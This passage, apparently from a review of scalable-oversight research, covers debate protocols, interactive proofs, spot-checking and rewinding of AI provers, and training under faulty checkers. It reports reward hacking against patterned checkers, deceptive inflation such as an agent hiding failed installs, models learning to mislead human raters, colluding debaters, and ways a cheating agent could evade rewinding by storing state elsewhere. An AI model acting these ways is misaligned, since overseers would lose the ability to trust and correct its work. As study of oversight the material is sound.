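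Even with a perfect predictor, the gate can approve actions that together are too risky. Suppose each of ten successive actions doubles the odds of harm. Each doubling is a difference of about 0.7, which is below a threshold of 1, so the gate approves every action. Together they raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 51%. The safety argument therefore also has to assume that a perfect predictor's approvals would keep the total risk within the agreed limit. Developers would have to establish this for each use, perhaps by setting a fixed limit on the total risk the system's actions can add.

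The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it specifies what contextualization must achieve without giving a complete algorithm. It does describe a way to refute the theory by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones within a narrow band. Finding many would show that R is large, but finding none would not prove that it is small.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports another objection, that Scientist AI may come too late to matter because leading AI systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio replies that it need not cost more than current methods and that developers could build it in stages. But the full design doesn't start from an existing language model, so a developer who wanted the argument to apply would have to train a new model from scratch.

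### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts affect the events they describe. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm. If a trusted system puts the risk at 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90%. Published forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, so a predictor that preferred one outcome could choose the forecast that made it more likely without making a detectable error.

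The SmartVault is less exposed to this problem because its predictor forecasts the results of a given plan, and the forecast affects the world mostly by determining which plan the system carries out. The problem returns if anyone else acts on the forecast. For example, an owner might call the police after seeing a predicted robbery.

In Scientist AI, the predictor treats the release of a forecast as an action whose effects it can predict. It can be asked how likely the bank is to fail if the system publishes 5%, and again for 90%. A published forecast q is consistent if

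q = Q(y | x, the system publishes q).

The bank has two consistent forecasts, and the auditable code outside the predictor chooses between them by a stated rule, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. This choice still determines the bank's future, but people can read and change the rule. Some events have no consistent forecast. If drivers avoid any road with a forecast jam risk of 50% or more, the real risk might be 10% after such a warning and 80% without one. The code could then publish the most accurate number available, just under 50%, which is still about 30 points too low, or it could publish nothing.

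To explain what stops the predictor from steering events anyway, Bengio and colleagues give a formal version of consequence-invariance based on symmetry. Suppose a counter moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step is to the right, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could then steer the counter toward +10 by publishing 75% whenever the counter was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

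The prior does not distinguish this world from its mirror image, in which left and right are swapped. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore assign the same probability to a step right from −5 as to a step left from +5. The steering predictor does not, because it assigns 75% to a step right from both positions.

An imperfect predictor may still have lopsided errors, so the requirement applies to the training process. Training must treat a predictor that steers towards +10 exactly as it treats the mirror-image predictor that steers towards −10. The paper points out that this symmetry does not rule out steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. How much the rule protects in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist there, which the paper does not analyse.

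### Harms that nobody thought to ask about

An honest predictor answers only the questions it is asked, so the owner of the SmartVault might ask only whether the diamond will be safe and approve a plan that protects it by filling the building with poisonous gas.

Broad questions help because they can cover dangers that nobody has discovered. Asking whether anyone will break into the user's computer, for example, covers every method of doing so. With Scientist AI, developers can state the harm H in ordinary language, and the predictor can spread its probability over several readings of the words, so that a dangerous reading makes the gate more cautious. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult question that they do not resolve, and say a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They add that H need not be perfect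 for their purposes, because it affects only the gate and the analysis. Training never rewards the predictor for avoiding H, so a flawed definition doesn't give it a flawed goal, but the gate will still let through any harm that the definition leaves out.

Christiano and colleagues hope that a small set of plain questions will be enough. When a forecast shows people who look safe and well, the overseer would ask whether they look that way for the ordinary reason, that they are safe and well. The answer should be no if the people are actors or if somebody has replaced them with lifelike machines. The overseer doesn't need to have imagined either possibility, or even to understand the true explanation, because learning that the ordinary explanation is false is enough.

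This leaves out questions about what would be good in the long run, which Christiano and colleagues would leave to people's future selves. People today would judge only whether they will be safe and able to think clearly over the next day or so, and would choose which of their possible future selves to trust with the next decision. Those future selves would choose in the same way, and the AI system would act on its best prediction of what the last of them would want. Small errors at each step can make this process go wrong, though the same is true of how people already shape their own futures.

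The chain can also be manipulated in ways nobody can see. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer and decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong at any point, so no plain question would expose the manipulation. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this future with others that would have looked equally good in advance. The person had no strong preference about which advertisement to watch, and after watching almost any other, they would have thought devoting their life to paperclips was a bad idea. This makes the decision suspect, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

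The comparison can mislead. If most breathable atmospheres slowly impaired people's judgment and only the normal one preserved it, the future in which people kept their judgment would look like the exception. The proposed remedy for such cases is a presumption in favour of the conditions people are used to. The method also requires the AI system to say what would have happened if other people, including hostile ones, had acted differently, which may be harder than getting it to report what it expects. The idea is presented as a best current guess that needs much more work to tell whether it is viable.

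## Can questioning a stronger system let a weak overseer verify its work?

A forecast helps an overseer only if the predictor is honest. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied interactive proofs, a kind of check that doesn't depend on honesty. A weak verifier questions a powerful prover, which may lie in any way, and decides from the replies whether to accept the prover's claim. In AI oversight, the prover is the agent, and the verifier is a person or a simple program that can consult a person.

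Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to it, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts the balls out of sight, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. If both balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, so it has a 1 in 2 chance of passing each round and about a 1 in a million chance of passing 20 in a row. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though it can't see the difference.

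A similar game settles some mathematical claims that have no known short certificate, such as the claim that two large networks have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which network the copy came from. If the structures were the same, the scrambled copy would match both equally well, and the prover would have to guess.

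An interactive proof needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim. In the game with the balls, a true claim always passes, and a false one passes k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that a verifier of this kind can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. The class includes finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Shamir's method turns the question into a claim about polynomials, which are expressions like x² + 3x + 1. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 100 can agree for at most 100 values of x. If the verifier picks x at random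 from a billion values, a false polynomial has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of passing. A single false step in a long computation becomes an error at almost every value of x, so one random test usually finds it.

### Human judgment as an oracle

Shamir's verifier has to evaluate the question at numbers that have no meaning in the original problem. It can do this when it has the full formula or program that defines the question. But many oversight questions depend on human judgment. A lawyer can judge whether a clause in a contract is misleading, but can't judge how misleading it would be with one of its letters replaced by an arbitrary number.

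Computer scientists model such a source of answers as an oracle, a black box like the one in Christiano's model. An oracle can also represent a web search, a sensor or a database. A result relativizes if it remains true when computations can consult an oracle, whatever the oracle is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about the power of interactive proofs, including Shamir's, do not relativize.

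According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This rule of thumb applies to tasks that involve human judgment. The classical methods still work when a program defines the whole task, as in arithmetic.

### Debate

One way to make interactive proofs relativize is to add a second prover that argues against the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

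*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a possible debate over a large code change. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The system that wrote the code traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library function. The system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up a version number and doesn't need to understand the whole change.

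A debate can be short because it follows one line of argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose the first debater, Alice, claims there are 78,500. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 78,500. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half that she has miscounted, and she has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, a single number is left. The judge only has to check 20 sums and test whether that number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers. If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had no winning reply.

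The general result extends the idea of a certificate, which lets a judge settle questions in NP. Let H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge still accepts answer x to question q after reading an opponent's reply y. The judge can then settle claims of the form

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

The claim that a delivery route is the shortest possible has this form. Alice proposes a route x, Bob tries to name a shorter route y, and the judge compares their lengths. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the same class Shamir showed could be verified with a single prover. The two-player result relativizes, because the judge only evaluates H on real statements and can ask a person to evaluate them.

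Perfect play is a strong assumption. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, but they say only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

### How much work does honesty take?

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the right counts. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. So although the debate would last only about 200 rounds, no real system could play the honest side.

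Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, not much more than it takes to solve the problem, while the dishonest debater may use unlimited computation. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Each side can question separate copies of the other that cannot communicate, so Alice can't change her record after hearing Bob's objection. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the work is.

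Contracts are the motivating example. A misplaced comma in a contract or law can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but paying experts to read whole contracts would make each training example too expensive. With this protocol, a rater would read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

A second version allows for human judgments that vary from person to person. Suppose an agent reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, following a plan that excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, the agent states how likely a human rater is to see such a flaw, say 75%. If its opponent objects to an estimate, raters judge only that study, and the agent wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

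The theorem assumes that the final answer is not too sensitive to these probabilities. If none of them changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments required grows with K², and the constants in the proof are so large that even with K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. The theorem shows that the number of human judgments need not grow with the length of the task, but it leaves open whether collecting that many would be practical.

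Chen and colleagues object that debate relies on two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. Doubly-efficient debate weakens the requirement of equal abilities, since an honest debater that can do the necessary work wins even against a far more powerful liar, but one side must still be truthful. Supporters of debate hope that training will ensure this, because exposing a lie wins the game. But if both systems have the same blind spot, or have learned to cooperate, neither will challenge the lie. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't object. If neither system has thought of specially crafted archives, Bob won't object to the faulty patch for the archive importer.

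### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debater can also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where the error is. In *Debate Update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges. They solved several problems by improving the rules, but had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate and which a dishonest debater can often build.

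For example, suppose N is a 600-digit product of two large primes. Quick tests show that N is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root of N, into 100 ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these 100 statements is false, but he can't tell which. If he challenges one at random, he will usually choose a true statement and lose. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can cheat without knowing which of her statements is false.

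The judge can't side with Bob just because he says there must be an error somewhere. If N were prime, Alice's argument would look the same, and a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint. Here the judge could also run the quick test, but there may be no such test for an argument about a contract or a research plan.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) observes that this version may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version that another AI system can judge is short. If the length grew with the cube of the number of steps, an argument that takes 10,000 steps for an AI judge would take a trillion for a person. Splitting the argument into parts and exploring only some of them would reduce the writing, but it would make obfuscation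 possible again.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice still divides her claim into parts, but Bob now gives each part a probability of being true. Alice has to pick a part and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, Bob can say that each of the 100 ranges has a 99% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent with exactly one false statement, so they give the judge no reason to believe Alice. Alice can't beat Bob because she can't find a range for which 99% is clearly wrong.

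*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can always find probabilities that she cannot reliably fault. The proof constructs Bob's strategy for one fixed Alice by playing her against herself many times. It therefore describes where training should settle if it works well, but doesn't guarantee that training gets there.

Bob can defeat some true arguments in the same way. Suppose Alice's correct argument has 100 steps that must all hold. If Bob lowers each step from 100% to 99%, the chance that all of them hold could be as low as zero, and Alice may be unable to show that any single estimate is unreasonable. The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore applies only if she can solve the parts of her argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little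 effect on the conclusion. An argument for a patch can be stable if it rests on many overlapping tests, because it survives some doubt about each test.

If a true claim has only unstable arguments, Alice loses. A dishonest Alice still loses on average whether or not her argument is stable, so instability makes the method less useful but not unsafe. The size of this effect depends on the task. To argue that a patch has no vulnerability, Alice has to rule out every line of attack, and one oversight makes the conclusion false, so security claims may often be hard to support with stable arguments.

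The main theorem in the original 2025 preprint contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability. The new definition uses the probability of each part by itself instead of its probability given the other parts.

### What experiments have found

Irving and colleagues tried the first version of debate on handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them, unlike debaters using ordinary language, who can make false statements.

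Experiments with language followed in 2023 and 2024. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises three such studies, which used human and AI judges. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultant and judge were both people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to bring up.

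Breaking an argument into pieces worked less well than the theory suggests. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. A protocol that sends one disputed step to a person depends on this kind of judgment.

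In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games: a debate, the deception game Mafia, a contest over backdoors hidden in code, and a war game. They measured ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means the stronger player should win about 10 games in 11. From the results, they estimated how often a chain of oversight would succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% in the war game. These rates fell further for larger gaps.

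Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answers to very hard exam questions. With some pairs of models, the answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but with other pairs they were not. When the researchers told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, the questioner usually rejected it. All of these experiments used tasks where the researchers knew the right answer or the rules determined the winner. This made success measurable but left out the tasks where oversight is hardest.

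### Why one prover is not enough in general

Debate needs a truthful system to oppose the lie, and developers may not know whether they have one. They would rather check work by questioning a single system, without having to trust it. In general, they can't do this efficiently if the task depends on an oracle.

Suppose an agent asks an oracle a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing one answer reverses the result. A cheating agent can pick one question at random, pretend the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest agent who had received that answer. Its replies are consistent with each other, so the verifier can detect the cheat only by asking the oracle that question. A verifier that asks 10,000 of the million questions catches the cheat 1% of the time.

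*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no scheme of this kind avoids this limit for every computation. It considers computations that query a random oracle, whose answer to one question gives no information about its answers to others. For some computations that take t steps, no verifier can succeed if its number of queries becomes a vanishing fraction of t as t grows. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds and the prover has limited computing power. Debate avoids the limit because an opponent that knows the true answers can point out the false one.

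Human judgments are not random, and few useful tasks depend on whether a count is odd. We can learn a good deal about similar clauses from a lawyer's opinion of one. The theorem therefore does not rule out methods that rely on some regularity in the task or in the oracle, and Chen and colleagues give one method of each kind.

### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose an agent reads a million customer complaints, judges whether each is about a late delivery, and reports whether most of them are. If the true share is 44%, the agent's judgments can support the answer "most" only if more than 6% of them are wrong. A random sample of the judgments is therefore likely to include an error.

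If more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, the probability that q random checks miss all of them is at most

(1 − ε)^q.

With ε = 5% and q = 90, this is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 0.99%. So if every false result requires more than 5% wrong answers, 90 checks will miss the errors less than 1% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the computation, so 90 checks are enough for a thousand judgments or a billion.

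If the verifier only checked random entries, a cheating agent could wait to hear which ones it wanted and give true answers for just those. To prevent this, the most efficient of Chen and colleagues' protocols for robust computations has the agent first write down every question and answer and send the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole record. Changing any entry afterwards would change the fingerprint. The agent then proves that the computation gives the claimed result when run on the recorded answers. Existing proof methods can handle this step because the recorded answers take the place of the oracle. Finally, the verifier picks entries at random, the agent reveals them, and the verifier checks them by asking the oracle the same questions.

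A wrong answer early in a task can also change which questions come later. An agent reviewing a contract might first ask which country's law applies, then choose all its other questions based on the answer. Robustness is defined to include the effects of each wrong answer on the rest of the computation. The contract review is not robust, since a single wrong answer at the start could reverse the conclusion.

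Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps less than it might seem when any one of many questions can decide the result. Suppose a result depends on each of 1,000 questions, and 101 people answer each one. Of the 101,000 answers, changing 51 answers to a single question is enough to reverse its majority and the result. A false result may therefore need only 0.05% of the answers to be wrong, and the verifier would have to check about 9,100 answers to have a 99% chance of finding a wrong one. Asking each of the 1,000 questions once would take less work. The task itself has to be robust, as when a conclusion draws on a lot of evidence and no single item matters much.

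The protocol also relies on a consistent oracle, but people make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues analyse reviews by a fallible person and find that each extra check helps catch false claims but also gives the reviewer another chance to wrongly reject a true one. If a reviewer makes a mistake on 1% of checks and rejects the work at the first failure, a flawless record has only a 40% chance of passing 90 checks. Allowing a few failures would help, but the reviewer would then need more checks to distinguish an honest record from a false one.

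Chen and colleagues' other method drops the robustness requirement and instead assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials differ at almost every point, so a single query to the oracle can be enough. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no known way to convert human judgment, because the verifier has to be able to query the oracle at points that don't correspond to real questions. Shamir's method fails for the same reason. Chen and colleagues present their method as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

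### Rewinding the prover

In most uses of interactive proofs, the prover runs on somebody else's computer. But developers who train an AI system control the machine it runs on, so they can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to replace the cryptographic fingerprint.

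Suppose the agent has finished its record and the verifier wants to see entries 17 and 5,204. The verifier asks for entry 17, restores the agent to the moment it finished the record, and asks for entry 5,204. The agent can't adjust its second reply to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first question. However it chooses its replies, they are the same as if it had fixed the whole record in advance.

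For robust computations, the number of oracle queries the verifier makes depends on ε and the chance of error it will accept, but not on the size of the task. With rewinding, no amount of computing power helps the agent cheat, whereas a fingerprint protects only against agents that can't break the cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage now that AI systems are finding attacks on cryptographic assumptions. In a test on an ordinary computation with no oracle, the prover also needed roughly half as much time with rewinding as with a leading cryptographic system.

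The main experiment used handwritten digits again, with a judge like the one in the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. The computation showed the judge many random six-pixel views of one image and reported whether more than half of its verdicts were for a particular digit. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). Direct evaluation requires one oracle query per view. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries, and the median was between 74 and 80 at every size. Its chance of accepting a false result was below 1 in 2⁴⁰.

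The spot-check formula explains why the number barely changed. Whatever the number of views, about 31% of the judge's verdicts would have had to be wrong to reverse a typical result. The chance that about 77 random checks would all miss those errors is 0.69⁷⁷, which is less than 1 in 2⁴¹. The verifier saved queries at every size, but it saved time only above roughly seven million views, because looking up a stored verdict takes almost no time. With slow human judgments, it would save time at far fewer views. On the larger tasks, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

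The researchers chose 50 images for which the result was robust, so the experiment doesn't show how common robustness is. They also point out that a verifier could have estimated this majority with a similar number of random views and no prover. The same is true of the customer complaints. The protocol becomes useful when a task processes the judgments further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, but nobody has tested it on such a task.

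Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee from rewinding fails if a cheating agent has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, the agent could record the first question in a file, a message or a database, then read it before answering the second. The verifier would have to restore all of these along with the agent, which is easy for a model running alone on one machine but much harder for an agent that works on the internet.

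### A method that the overseer can describe

Zhang and colleagues observe that both the formal work on debate and the single-prover protocols define a correct answer by human judgment. If people consistently misjudge something, a proof will confirm that the agent's result agrees with their misjudgment. For 16 years, everyone who reviewed FFmpeg's code missed its flaw. A protocol that asked those reviewers whether each part of the code was safe could have certified the whole library as safe.

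Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on some of its questions. Robust computations tolerate a small share of wrong answers, but one flaw that all reviewers miss can make a program unsafe.

The verifier must also know which computation it is checking. In Chen and colleagues' protocols, it starts with a short description of the computation, and in Guan and colleagues' general protocol, it reads the full description once in advance. To check the importer patch this way, somebody would have to write down a procedure that determines whether the patch is safe, given enough human answers. As with a formal specification, a valid proof would not reveal anything the procedure left out.

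The overseer could instead supply a description of the agent's own neural network, since the network is also a computation. A proof could then confirm that the network produced this patch. But a network that writes unsafe patches would pass this check as easily as one that writes good ones.

Debate requires less of the overseer in this respect. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols, the agent devises its own plan and writes a justification for every step, while its opponent looks for a wrong step. The overseer doesn't have to think of the method, but a person with enough time must be able to judge each step of the justification. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that very powerful systems may carry out computations that have no such justification short enough to write down. Christiano's example of an agent defending a computer network may be such a case.

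## What does an agent learn when the checker can be fooled?

Every practical checker makes mistakes. A test suite passes some broken programs, and a tired reviewer rejects some good ones. Someone who uses a checker once can treat its error rate as fixed, but during training the agent's answers change in response to the checker's verdicts, so the error rate can change too. Whether it does depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn.

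### Two checkers that are wrong 10% of the time

Suppose an agent trains on a hard mathematics problem. At first, 5% of its answers are correct, 85% are plainly wrong, and 10% are "hollow" (wrong, but written like careful solutions). Consider two possible checkers. One gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of answers. The other is wrong only about hollow answers, which it always accepts. An audit before training would find that each checker is wrong 10% of the time.

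With the random checker, a correct answer has a 90% chance of earning the reward and a wrong one has a 10% chance. The difference is 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. In the simple softmax model from earlier, the agent therefore takes 1.25 times as long to learn as it would with a perfect checker, but on average its learning follows the same course and it ends up answering correctly.

The patterned checker always gives the full reward to both correct and hollow answers. Hollow answers start out twice as common, so training reinforces them more often and their lead grows. The last column shows the results once this checker accepts 96% of answers.

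| | Before training | After training, random errors | After training, patterned errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | nearly 100% | 8% |
| Hollow answers | 10% | almost none | 88% |
| Plainly wrong answers | 85% | almost none | 4% |
| Answers accepted | 14% (random), 15% (patterned) | about 90% | 96% |
| Verdicts that are wrong | 10% | 10% | 88% |

A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would prefer the patterned checker. The damage also depends on the problem. If the agent had started with 20% correct answers and 10% hollow ones, the correct answers would eventually have replaced the hollow ones because they were more common at the start.

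### Does this happen in real training?

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards and related methods. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Let a be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. If its mistakes are otherwise random, they multiply the learning signal by

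1 − a − b,

which is 0.8 for the random checker above. At zero, the verdicts carry no information, and below zero, training pushes the agent towards wrong answers.

Some models learn well despite a great deal of random error in their rewards. In one of the studies, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower an agent's final accuracy if training stops after a fixed number of steps.

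The clearest evidence on patterned errors comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can always check the answer correctly, and deliberately added errors to the checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format, and the errors only delayed training.

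Accepting wrong answers did more harm. One faulty checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about the fiftieth training step, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Since almost all answers then earned the same reward, the models had little to learn from, and their accuracy stopped improving.

Other faulty checkers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. One word fitted easily into an ordinary solution, so the model added it and otherwise worked much as before. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Another word led the model to write out a computer program and invent the result instead. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

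The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that an error pattern on one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while the matching two-sided pattern caused only a plateau, despite its higher error rate. The one-sided pattern presumably draws the agent away from the right answer because it is not centred there, as the two-sided pattern is.

Checkers that nobody has tampered with can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with an AI judge in which 94% of the agent's outputs became the same empty phrase. With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers. AI judges are more prone to this than simple rules because, when they err, they tend to accept wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge accepted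 33.6% of the wrong answers.

A patterned error does less harm if the agent can't cause it. In one study, for example, overly lenient tests on some programming tasks raised the training score by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

This evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several of the main results come from a single training run or a single pairing of agent and judge. The review found no studies that trained agents on long, multi-step tasks with a faulty checker, so the evidence on those tasks comes from audits of the checkers.

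Some of models' apparent tolerance for bad rewards may come from having memorized popular test problems, though researchers still disagree about the cause. One Qwen model gained 21.4 percentage points on a standard mathematics benchmark from training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. When given the first 60% of each problem, the same model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

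Repairing a checker helps, but agents can find new weaknesses. In one study, researchers trained a judge to reject inputs known to fool it, which prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A new search then found other inputs that the repaired versions of the judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they used the perfect checker on every tenth step, runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the agent kept producing the answers that fooled the faulty checker.

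### What if the overseer sees only part of the result?

An overseer with sound judgment can still be fooled if it doesn't see everything that happened. In 2024, research on this problem was mainly theoretical. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed training in which the agent sees the whole situation but the human rater sees only part of it, such as a log file.

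Let G be the true value of what happened and G_obs the value that the rater expects after seeing the visible part. Let E⁺ be the amount by which the rater overrates the result and E⁻ the amount by which the rater underrates it. Then

G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻.

With enough comparisons, ordinary reward learning recovers G_obs, so the agent learns to maximise how good its work looks. Suppose one agent's work looks best on average, another's is actually best on average, and neither agent is best on both measures. The first agent's work looks better than the second's but is worse, so its average E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. The rater therefore overrates the first agent more than the second or underrates it less.

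Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, though the agent need not intend to deceive. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to make its good work visible. Their example is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

Another of their examples, simplified here and given made-up values, shows how inflation arises. An agent has to install a program, and the installation fails half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error message is worth −5, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −6. Not trying is worth 0, but the log is silent, just as it is after a hidden failure. A rater who assigns probability p to a hidden failure when the log is silent gives that log a score of −6p.

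An agent that installs the program openly scores 0.5 on average. An agent that hides its failures scores 3 − 3p, where p is how often the rater suspects a cover-up, so hiding scores higher whenever p is below 5/6. Even when the rater suspects a cover-up 80% of the time, hiding scores 0.6, although its true average value is 0.

Lang and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, taking account of what the rater couldn't see, in four small simulations where they knew exactly what the simulated rater would believe. The agent learned the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, different sets of values would have produced exactly the same ratings, so the agent couldn't have learned which set the rater held from any amount of feedback. Real developers would also have to work out what each rater believes about the part they can't see.

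### A finding about human feedback, and its correction

In the best-known experiment on this problem, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained language models on rewards meant to imitate human judgment. The models either answered a question about a long story and argued for their answer, or wrote a program. People then judged whether the work was correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

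People approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, but the work was hardly more correct. The share of wrong work that people approved rose by 24 points on the story questions and 18 points on the programs. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the training was very unusual. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. The agent therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward arguments only for sounding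 right.

They repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer language model, longer inputs and a reward model that could read the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen. When they restored the original truncation but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the change of model also mattered.

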